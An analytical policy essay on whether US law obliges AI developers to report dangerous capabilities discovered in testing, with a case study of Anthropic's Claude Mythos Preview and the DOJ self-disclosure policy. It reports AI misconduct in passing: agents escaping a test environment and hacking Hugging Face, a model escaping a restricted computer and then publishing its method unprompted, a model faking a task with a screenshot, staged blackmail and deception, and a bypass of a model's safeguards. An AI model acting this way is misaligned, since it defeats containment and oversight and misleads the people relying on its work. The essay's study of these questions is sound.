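# Reporting Dangerous AI Capabilities When No Law Has Been Broken

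## What a capability discovery is and why it is rarely an offence

Companies that build advanced AI models test them, partly to learn whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A finding that it could is a capability discovery, whether or not anyone has come to harm. In the United States, a company can often keep such a discovery to itself. Merken and Scarcella (2026) wrote in the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a company may have no clear duty to tell the public about alarming behaviour it finds in a test, so long as no data has leaked, investors are unaffected, no consumer has been harmed and no industry-specific reporting rule applies.

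A government might want to know about a model's hacking ability well before the public does. But Merken and Scarcella found no reporting system that generally requires companies to disclose dangerous AI behaviour when they discover it.

Under self-disclosure programmes, prosecutors treat a firm more leniently if it reports its own violations of law. The US Justice Department, for example, may issue a declination, a decision not to bring charges it could have brought. A firm that has broken no law has no charges to avoid, so these programmes give it no incentive to report.

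### Hazards, near misses, incidents and violations

Safety engineers distinguish a danger from the event in which it does damage, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) applies this distinction to AI. A hazard is a condition of the system that could lead to harm. Once the system interacts with the outside world, the hazard can give rise to an event, which is a near miss if it could have caused harm but did not, and a harm event if it did. Wei and Heim count both as incidents. Reporting laws mostly use "incident" more narrowly, for an event in which an AI system caused harm or one that the law lists as reportable. The narrower sense is the useful one for working out who must report what.

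A dangerous capability is a hazard. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that language models could blackmail and deceive, in staged scenarios where no real person was threatened. Wei and Heim list this result among harms, though it fits their own definition of a hazard.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) gives a mild example of a near miss. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable models, reported that a model asked to update a web app had instead taken a screenshot of a fake version. This did no harm in a test, but it could have harmed a business that trusted the screenshot.

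In the clearest recent incident, in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models got out of an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, an outside company that runs a platform for sharing AI models.

A violation is a breach of a legal rule, and it need not involve any danger. According to METR's (2026) summary, California's SB 53 requires large developers to report on the internal use of their models every three months. A developer that forgot to file one of these reports would be in violation even if the quarter had been uneventful.

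One event can fall into several of these categories. The Hugging Face break-in was an incident, and California says it also involved violations. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), the state accuses the company of deficient safety procedures, of knowingly testing a dangerous product without oversight and of misleading the public. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations. A capability discovery in a well-run test is only a hazard, provided nothing escapes and nobody lies about the result.

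Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses happen up to 300 times as often as harm events. AI may not follow the same proportions. Mandatory reporting generally covers severe events such as deaths, serious injuries and certain accidents, though some systems in nuclear power and civil aerospace appear to cover hazards as well. A law limited to severe harm would exclude near misses. It would also exclude every capability discovery, because a dangerous capability is a hazard rather than an event.

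### Why the finding itself is not normally a crime

A criminal offence usually requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness (consciously running an unjustified risk). When a company discovers that its model is dangerous, that knowledge can supply part of the guilty state of mind, but having it is not a prohibited act.

The main US hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who access computers without authorisation. A developer that has its model attack servers the developer owns has authorised the access. Federal law on biological weapons covers anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, and a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen is none of these. Legislatures can make possession alone a crime, as Congress did with unregistered machine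 guns, but Congress has done nothing comparable for model capabilities. In September 2026, Merken and Scarcella could not point to any single federal law specifically for the companies developing highly capable AI.

If an autonomous AI system committed an alleged crime, they write, the Justice Department could use existing fraud, securities and cyber statutes to argue that the developer "recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct to occur". An earlier test report would be obvious evidence for that argument. But the argument requires misconduct, and a contained test involves none. Florida's criminal investigation of ChatGPT also followed an actual event, a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. ConsumerAffairs (2026) describes the investigation as an inquiry into whether the chatbot played a role in the shooting.

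### Where a finding does touch existing law

A company can still face legal trouble for what it does after the finding, most simply for lying about it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can pursue a company that conceals known dangers or makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards. A developer would also risk a fraud case if it told investors that its model could not hack while holding a test report showing that it could.

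The specific rules on disclosure to investors are less help. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, meaning important to investors, and must describe its nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the business. A test showing that a model can break into other people's computers is not a cybersecurity incident at the company that ran the test. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to define material AI incidents. Its examples were systematic model failures, major outages, errors that require remedies for many customers, and loss of access to another firm's essential model. They do not include the discovery of a dangerous ability in a model that works properly.

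Data-breach laws similarly apply only when data has been exposed. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information, and federal statutes add duties in industries such as health care and finance.

California's new AI statute requires AI companies with more than $500 million in revenue to disclose how they assess the risk of a model escaping human control or helping someone develop bioweapons, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company that left a serious finding out of a document it must publish could be breaking the law. It may not have to report the finding separately, however. Arnold and Llerena point out that California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of reportable incident in identical terms, and three of the four require actual harm.

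Export controls apply to a model regardless of what the company has said about it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The official in charge of export controls later told a House committee that the move had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported. The department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). While the requirement was in force, giving a foreign person access without a licence could have been an offence, though the same act had been lawful on 11 June and the models had not changed.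 The order followed a public release, not a confidential report of a test result, but a developer deciding whether to tell the US government about a dangerous model still has reason to take it into account.

Finally, a company might release a model knowing what it can do and taking no precautions. The finding then supplies the state of mind and the release supplies an act, which is about as close as a capability discovery comes to being part of a crime. Civil authorities already make similar arguments. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Its complaint seeks to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for reckless and wilful conduct.

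### How knowledge raises the cost of a later lawsuit

Most of the legal risk from a capability discovery is civil, and most of it arises later, if someone is hurt. A claimant suing for negligence must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it and so caused the damage. Foreseeability matters at every step, because a company need not guard against dangers that no reasonable developer would have anticipated. A dated test report makes that defence very hard to make, because it shows that the company did anticipate the danger.

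The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI uses the same reasoning, although it relies on unfair-competition and public-nuisance law instead of negligence. The state argues that the Hugging Face attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also cites as evidence against the company that OpenAI has talked publicly about the risk of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

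Knowledge of a danger can also increase an award. Punitive damages go beyond compensation, and in California a plaintiff can win them by proving malice, which includes a wilful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. Test results are good evidence of such disregard. In Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company, which concerned a Ford Pinto that caught fire after a rear-end collision, the jury heard about Ford's own crash tests and awarded $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, and an appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981.

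Plaintiffs can also use a company's own documents to show what it knew. Once a US civil suit is under way, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and engineers' routine test reports seldom count as confidential legal advice. State authorities can demand documents before a suit begins. The California Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September 2026, about seven weeks before the state sued (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

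California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. But it also says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state put that figure in its complaint, and Attorney General Rob Bonta used it in his statement to the press. Lawyers for other developers can see that the state used OpenAI's own disclosure against it.

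However, one advocate of shared incident tracking, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, argued that companies in litigation have to show they acted reasonably, and that a record of monitoring, learning from incidents and making improvements is evidence of due diligence. This seems right but incomplete. Not knowing about a danger is a weak defence anyway, because under negligence law a company is also judged on what a reasonable developer would have found out. A test report is most damaging to a company that read it and did nothing. But nobody can be sure on the day of the finding whether a jury will later think the response was enough, and that worry may discourage testing in the first place.

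### Reporting duties, safe harbours and conditional immunity

One remedy is a reporting duty, a legal obligation to tell an authority about a specified event or finding within a set time. Its effect depends heavily on the trigger, the event or finding that makes the duty apply. Wei and Heim report that when some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, companies did not report thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw a 13.1% fall in consumer complaints about data breaches. A trigger that depends on harm leaves a much larger gap for capability discoveries than the encryption exemption did for data breaches. The deadline is easier to get right. Wei and Heim suggest that for severe incidents a company could send a short notice soon after discovery and fill in the details as it investigates, and a legislature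 could treat findings the same way.

By itself, a duty to report makes silence riskier but leaves the risks of reporting unchanged. Legislators can reduce those risks with a safe harbour, a rule in a statute that protects anyone who meets its conditions from stated legal consequences. Under US copyright law, for example, a website that hosts users' uploads can avoid damages for their infringements if, among other conditions, it takes material down when notified. An AI version might protect a developer that tests to a set standard and reports what it finds.

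Conditional immunity frees a person who makes a report from a penalty for the matter reported, but the person loses it by failing a condition such as promptness or good faith. A good-faith report is prompt, truthful and reasonably complete, and is not an attempt to escape the consequences of deliberate wrongdoing. Conditional immunity overlaps with safe harbour, since a legislature can write an immunity into a statute as a safe harbour.

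Someone has to decide whether the law protects the report or the conduct it describes. A use limit protects only the report. Anyone subject to the limit may not use the report as evidence against the reporter, but liability for the conduct remains. In US aviation's version of this, NASA collects safety reports from people in the industry, and the aviation regulator cannot use them in enforcement, with certain exceptions.

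Suppose a developer tells a federal agency in March that its model can break into hospital networks. It releases the model in April with no new safeguards, and in June a criminal uses it to shut a hospital down. Under a use limit that applied in civil suits, the hospital's lawyers could not show a jury the March report. They could still sue over the April release and prove what the company knew from engineers' emails or the original test results, unless the limit covered those too. Under conditional immunity, the two sides would argue over what "the matter reported" covered. If it covered only the finding, the company would gain very little, because the finding broke no law. If it also covered the release, the company would be immune for a reckless release because it had filed a report.

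A promise of protection from federal prosecutors does not bind a state attorney general or an injured hospital, and either could still sue. Preventing those lawsuits takes legislation. A developer that has committed no crime has more reason to worry about them than about federal prosecution.

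## Claude Mythos Preview: a dangerous capability found in testing

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic let its staff start using an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Before doing so, it held a 24-hour review to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, because early signs of the model's general ability had worried it. Over the next six weeks staff found that Mythos Preview could discover unknown flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them, often with no human help after the first instruction. On 7 April Anthropic announced the model, published its test results and said it would not release the model to the general public.

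### What the tests found

Finding a software flaw and writing an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, are separate skills. Mythos Preview differed most from earlier models in writing exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment, as Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026).

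The Firefox test was easier than attacking a real user because it left out some of the browser's defences. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), nearly every successful run also relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models.

In another test, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Opus 4.6 got no higher than the third step, which it reached once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth step, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find an exploit overnight and had a working one by morning.

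In outside tests, an early version of the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network, a task that would take an expert more than ten hours. No other leading model had managed this. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and the same version failed on a simulation of industrial equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up in a field that was already improving quickly.

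Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in areas such as coding and reasoning. A reporting duty that covered only models built for hacking would therefore not have applied to this model.

The testing seems to have been lawful. Anthropic ran open-source programs on isolated machines and examined closed-source software offline, under the terms on which its owners invite people to look for flaws. In one episode, a tester's simulated user told an earlier version of the model to escape from a restricted computer and send a message to the researcher. The model did both, and then, without being told to, posted details of its method on several obscure public websites. This went beyond a hazard and was at least a near miss, so a law could require a report of it without requiring one about the model's hacking ability.

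### The restricted release and Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Anyone with access to it could have looked for the same flaws and exploited them. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at developing exploits as one of the main reasons for holding it back.

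Anthropic states in a footnote to the system card that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its assessment under that policy concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. The assessment covered chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and the automation of research, but did not include hacking as a category. A legal duty to report that relied on a developer's own assessment of catastrophic risk might therefore have produced no report, even though the company thought the model too dangerous to sell.

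Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model through Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to scan their own and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 2 June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

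Anthropic could follow an established practice for reporting the individual flaws. Human reviewers checked the most serious ones, and the company told the software's maintainers and promised to publish details within 135 days of each report. It had no comparable practice for deciding where to report the larger discovery that a model could now find thousands of such flaws.

### Whom Anthropic told, and when

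Many of the partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. The public also had some warning, though Anthropic had not planned it. In March, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was testing a model that posed security risks, and shares in cybersecurity firms fell, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Touts AI Cybersecurity Project With Big Tech Partners* (2026).

US officials knew by 7 April. An Anthropic official said the company had been briefing the Commerce Department, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and "a broader array of actors", according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). The official would not say whether those actors included the Pentagon, with which Anthropic had been in dispute for months.

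Not every agency that was briefed could use the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks later CISA, the civilian agency that helps protect critical infrastructure from hackers, still had no access. The National Security Agency had access, although the Defense Department, which oversees it, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Officials with access to Mythos learned things that they could not have learned from a briefing. In June an official confirmed that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, the model broke into almost all of those systems within hours.

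### How large the jump was

Most of the April evidence came from Anthropic, which stood to gain from a reputation for powerful models. The research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026. It combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, mostly tests of writing exploits, into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

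The practical gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations may simply have searched harder because so much free use was on offer. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked open-source program, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered.

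A government would have had to act before anyone could settle how large the jump was. If a reporting duty had applied only once outsiders agreed on its size, the report would have arrived in June at the earliest, when GPT-5.5 was already out. A workable trigger has to depend on what the developer believes after testing, even though some reports may turn out to be overstated.

### What the law required and what was voluntary

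California law probably required Anthropic to publish some of what it disclosed about Mythos Preview. SB 53 requires a developer to post a report when it deploys a new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments. The statute counts supplying a model to outside organisations for their own use as deployment, so Project Glasswing probably qualified. The system card contains several items on the statute's list, such as how to contact the company and what kind of output the model produces, but at more than 240 pages it is far longer than a summary. Anthropic said it published the card because documenting the model was important even without general access.

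The federal briefings were voluntary, as far as the public record shows. Two years earlier they might have been mandatory, because President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect developers' safety-test results, including results on finding and exploiting software flaws. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each voluntarily agreed to give a Commerce Department body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models for testing before and after release. CAISI was reportedly testing Mythos Preview in April. This access lets government staff discover a capability themselves rather than depend on the developer's account of it.

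The weakness of voluntary testing is that a developer can stop submitting its models. In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had bypassed that body, according to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, but developers can decline this vetting too.

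Companies can also tell one another about dangerous capabilities. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its member firms had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". The Mythos Preview finding fits the last category almost exactly, and that category doesn't require anyone to have been harmed. But the agreement provides for sharing among member firms, so a finding could circulate among competitors without reaching a government.

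### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Existing partners received Claude Mythos 5, and the public received Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Three days later the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement for foreign access to both models. It used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a licence for specified exports. Mayer Brown called this extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might obtain the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military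 intelligence* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

The immediate cause was that researchers at Amazon had found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software flaws. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official told Axios that Anthropic had known someone could bypass the safeguards and had released the model anyway. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release. Anthropic and the administration had already clashed over access to Mythos for a foreign organisation that the White House linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

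Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It later tested the Amazon technique and found that weaker models, including some from other developers, could identify the same flaws. Export lawyers doubted the order's legal basis because customers use these models remotely, which the regulations do not treat as an export. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked for the factual basis for the claimed military-intelligence risk.

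On 26 June, the government let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In his letter, Lutnick noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The remaining controls ended on 30 June. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published that day, Anthropic promised the government early access to any model that "materially advance[s] the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security. A legislature could borrow that wording for a trigger, since it depends on what a model can do and does not require harm to have occurred. As a company promise, it carries no statutory penalty.

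Nothing Anthropic had reported about Mythos Preview led directly to the order, but the April disclosures probably contributed indirectly, because they had already alarmed officials about what this family of models could do. A lawyer advising another developer could cite the episode for or against reporting. The government imposed no controls for about two months after the first known briefings, and the NSA used the model during that time. But Anthropic's record of cooperation did not prevent the eventual order, which also covered Mythos 5, a model the company had never offered to the public.

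### The common test

The situation just before the April announcement is a fair test of any reporting regime, whether a law in force or a proposal such as the AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill. A developer has learned from its own tests that an unreleased model is far better at hacking than any earlier model. Nobody has been harmed, unlike in the Hugging Face break-in, and the developer has broken no law. The test leaves out the escape from the restricted computer, because a rule about incidents might cover that for other reasons. The questions are whether a government would learn of the finding before the model's release under the regime, and what the developer would risk by reporting it.

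## The US Justice Department's policy on corporate self-disclosure

On 10 March 2026, four weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US Justice Department published its Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy. The policy is the department's main self-disclosure programme and sets out what a company can expect if it reports its own crimes. It covers all the department's corporate criminal cases except antitrust ones, which have a separate leniency programme. It replaced the differing policies of individual divisions and of the US Attorneys' offices, the department's regional branches.

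The department's offer of leniency has grown more generous over ten years. *The Disclosure Calculus* (Andrews, Lew and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2016 pilot for foreign bribery cases. Before the pilot, companies that confessed to bribery had no assurance of leniency. In 2023 the Criminal Division adopted a presumption, in all its corporate cases, against charging companies that met its conditions. Lawyers still thought the benefits were too unclear, according to Reuters' *New DOJ corporate enforcement and voluntary disclosure policy brings uniformity* (2026), and in May 2025 the division turned the presumption into a promise. The 2026 policy extends that promise across the department.

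### What a company gains and what it still pays

Under its *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies*, the Department of Justice "will decline to prosecute" a company that voluntarily discloses misconduct to one of the department's criminal offices, cooperates fully with the investigation and remedies the misconduct in good time, if there are no aggravating circumstances.

A former Fraud Section official called the 2026 policy "essentially the Criminal Division's policy word for word", Lexology reported. The Department of Justice's earlier *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* sets out what full cooperation requires. A company must hand over every relevant fact that legal privilege does not protect, including facts about each person involved, and volunteer evidence that prosecutors have not asked for. To remedy the misconduct, it must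 find the root cause, discipline the people responsible and run an effective compliance programme.

Aggravating circumstances include a serious offence, misconduct that was widespread in the company, severe harm, and a criminal record. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that prosecutors may now consider any criminal conviction or settlement from the past five years, and older ones if the misconduct was similar. Prosecutors can still decline to charge a company in an aggravated case, but they have not promised to.

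A declination spares the company a criminal fine and an outside monitor. The company must still give up what it gained from the crime and compensate any victims. In June 2026 the German technology company Bosch avoided prosecution over exports to the sanctioned Chinese company Huawei but agreed to pay $36 million, according to Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy*.

A second tier covers companies that cooperated and put things right but do not qualify for a declination, either because they reported in good faith but did not meet the definition of voluntary self-disclosure (a "near miss") or because of aggravating circumstances. Unless those circumstances are especially serious, the department offers a non-prosecution agreement, under which it brings no charges as long as the company keeps to the agreed terms. The agreement lasts less than three years and involves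 no monitor. The fine is 50% to 75% below the bottom of the range in the federal sentencing guidelines.

The first near-miss agreement came in October 2026. Extreme Networks, which makes networking equipment, had sold products and services to a Russian weapons manufacturer owned by a sanctioned entity. It reported the sales only when press coverage was imminent, so it did not qualify for a declination. It agreed to pay a fine of about $488,000 and forfeit the same amount, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026).

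In all other cases prosecutors choose the outcome, and the fine reduction cannot exceed 50%. Suppose the guidelines give a range of $20 million to $40 million. A near-miss company would pay between $5 million and $10 million. A company that kept quiet, got caught and then cooperated fully could also pay as little as $10 million, if prosecutors gave it the maximum reduction from the bottom of the range. Andrews and colleagues observe that even some companies that have committed crimes wait, because the department may never find out and they can still get a reduction for cooperating if it does.

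### The definition of voluntary self-disclosure, applied to the common test

National Law Review's *The DOJ’s New Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) reproduces the definition, which requires a company to make "a good faith disclosure of the misconduct to the appropriate Department component". The developer in the common test could send its results to the department's National Security Division, but it would have no misconduct to disclose. Its finding therefore would not meet the definition, and a prosecutor would not need to consider the remaining requirements.

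Someone might propose adapting the policy by replacing "misconduct" with "dangerous capability". Most of the definition would then fit the Mythos Preview finding, but some of it would work badly.

One difficulty in adapting the policy is that disclosures made only to regulators, states or civil enforcement agencies "generally do not qualify", although prosecutors may accept one made in good faith if the circumstances justify it. Anthropic briefed the Commerce Department and CISA, both outside the Justice Department. An adapted policy with the same rule might give a company no credit for telling only CISA, yet reward one that told only prosecutors.

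The department must also not have already known about the misconduct. A developer in the common test would probably meet this condition, but the more people it had briefed elsewhere in government, the greater the chance that one of them had already told the department. The condition makes sense for crimes, because prosecutors have little reason to reward a company for information they already have. But for a hazard, a government would want the developer to tell every agency that could help.

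The company must not already have been required to disclose the misconduct to the department. The developer easily meets this condition, since Anthropic's briefings to the federal government appear to have been voluntary.

Disclosure must also come before "an imminent threat of disclosure or government investigation". *Fortune*'s March report about the model would have made this condition harder for Anthropic to meet. In an earlier bribery case, Andrews and colleagues report, prosecutors refused to treat a disclosure by the aviation company AAR as voluntary because foreign media had already covered irregularities and an independent source had alerted the department. AAR had not known that the government was aware. If an adapted policy followed that case, a leak could reduce the reward for disclosure just when officials most needed technical details that journalists might not have, such as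 which software the model can break.

Finally, the company must report within a reasonably prompt time after becoming aware of the misconduct, and must prove that it did. The policy sets no fixed limit, but a department official said in 2023 that most companies that disclosed within about six months had met the standard, while the chemicals company Albemarle failed it after about nine. Anthropic, which disclosed its finding publicly after six weeks, would have met it comfortably. But under the six-month guide, another developer with the same finding could have waited until late August, after Anthropic had released a model of the same class to the public.

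Even a perfect disclosure under the existing policy would not benefit the developer, because prosecutors would have no charge to decline and no fine to reduce. Similarly, the US aviation regulator's penalty waiver for pilots who promptly report mistakes benefits only those who would otherwise face a penalty.

The drawbacks would remain, however. Andrews and colleagues list legal fees, disruption to the business, damage to reputation and civil lawsuits among the things a company should weigh before it discloses. A developer that sent its test results to criminal prosecutors would risk all of these, and would also invite the prosecutors to compare the results with everything it had told customers and investors. A lawyer concerned only with the company's legal exposure would advise against disclosing.

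### When a statute requires the report

If a law required companies to report dangerous capabilities, silence about such a finding would be a violation. If the law made that violation a federal crime, a company that missed the deadline could disclose the breach to prosecutors, and the policy could reward it for doing so. The policy covers only criminal cases, so if the only penalty were a civil fine, the agency that collects it would need its own leniency programme. Federal prosecutors also cannot offer a declination for breach of a state reporting law, since they don't enforce it.

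Suppose Congress made it a crime for a developer to knowingly fail to report a dangerous capability to the Commerce Department within ten days of finding it. A company finds such a capability on 1 June, says nothing, and reports itself to the Justice Department in July. The policy could spare the company a charge for failing to report, and the disclosure would reveal the capability about a month late. A company that reported on time would have committed no crime and would need no leniency. The new duty would therefore prompt most of the reporting, and the policy would only encourage companies that missed the deadline to come forward.

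A company might also worry that a report made under a legal duty no longer counts as voluntary. Under the policy that US Attorneys' offices used in 2023, a company lost credit if a regulation, a contract or an earlier settlement with the Justice Department already obliged it to disclose (Ballard Spahr, 2023). A general AI reporting duty could have triggered that rule, whichever agency received the reports. Under the narrower 2026 definition, a company loses credit only if it was already obliged to disclose the misconduct to the department itself.

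Government contractors offer the closest comparison. Federal procurement rules require them to report credible evidence of certain crimes, including fraud and bribery connected with a contract, to the contracting agency and its inspector general. Seyfarth's *Navigating DOJ’s New Voluntary Self-Disclosure Framework in Government Contracting* (2026) concludes that such a report can often still earn credit for voluntary disclosure, because the contractor is not required to make it to the Justice Department. Another law firm, Bradley, calls the answer "nuanced" and advises contractors to consider telling the department at the same time. Both firms are advising clients rather than reporting a ruling, but the definition's wording supports them.

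By the same reasoning, a duty to report dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department, CISA or a state agency would not by itself disqualify a company from credit. A duty to report to the FBI would be riskier, because the FBI is part of the Justice Department. The company could still argue that the law required it to report only the capability, while the definition concerns an obligation to report misconduct, but prosecutors might or might not accept that argument. A legislature could avoid the question by choosing a different recipient or by stating in the law that a required report does not disqualify the company from credit.

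The order of events matters more. Say a developer reports a capability to Commerce on Monday, and a Commerce official notices that the company told customers the opposite and calls a prosecutor on Wednesday. When the company confesses on Friday, the Justice Department already knows. The company might still receive the near-miss terms, and prosecutors may count its report to Commerce towards cooperation, but it has lost the promised declination. The department's Tax Division once had a rule for this problem, since superseded, which gave a company that had first gone to the tax authorities or another appropriate regulator 15 days to tell the division as well. A similar grace period for AI developers would remove one reason to delay a safety report while lawyers look for crimes.

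A Justice Department investigation should not delay a legally required report either. Prosecutors sometimes ask a company to postpone interviews or other steps so that its internal inquiry doesn't interfere with theirs. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the 2026 policy still allows the company to do what the law requires during that time if it notifies the department in advance.

### A company that misstates what it found

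The policy does apply when a developer has committed a crime in connection with a finding, most likely by lying about it. In a hypothetical case, a company's tests show on 1 March that its new model can write working attacks on common web browsers. On 15 March its chief executive, who has read the results, tells investors in a funding round that testing found no significant hacking ability. Sales staff repeat this to a hospital group, which buys the model for its network. On 4 May an engineer who ran the tests reports the contradiction to the company's lawyers and to the Justice Department.

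Federal fraud law broadly covers knowingly making false statements about important facts to obtain money or property, and both statements could qualify. If the chief executive had not seen the results, the case would be much weaker, because a mistaken statement is not normally fraud. The capability itself is still not a crime, so the misconduct the company can disclose is lying about it.

The engineer's report to the department would ordinarily prevent the company's disclosure from counting as voluntary, since the department now knows of the misconduct. Under an exception for this situation, the company can still qualify if it reports as soon as reasonably practicable, and no later than 120 days after the engineer's internal report (here, by 1 September). Its lawyers would be unwise to use all of that time, because the chief executive knew on 15 March that the statement was false, and prosecutors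 might argue that the company did too.

The case would probably go to the department's new Fraud Division. Its prosecutors must follow the department's wider corporate enforcement policies, according to MLex's *New US DOJ Fraud Division gets marching orders for corporate investigations*. The division issued its first declination under the policy in July 2026, to Campus Eye Management, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses First DOJ Fraud Declination*. But a lie about hacking ability may receive harsher treatment than an ordinary business fraud. In a memo, the department instructed prosecutors to place "great weight" on certain factors, including threats to national security, when they consider charges, according to Law360's *DOJ Outlines New Corporate Fraud Enforcement Priorities*.

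If nobody has used the model to cause harm and the lie affected only these two deals, the company has a reasonable claim to a declination. It would give up its profit on the hospital contract and compensate the hospital and the investors for their losses. Because the chief executive took part in the lie, prosecutors could call the misconduct egregious, and they might then offer a non-prosecution agreement with a reduced fine instead. If a criminal had already used the model to shut down a hospital, the severity of the harm would also count against the company.

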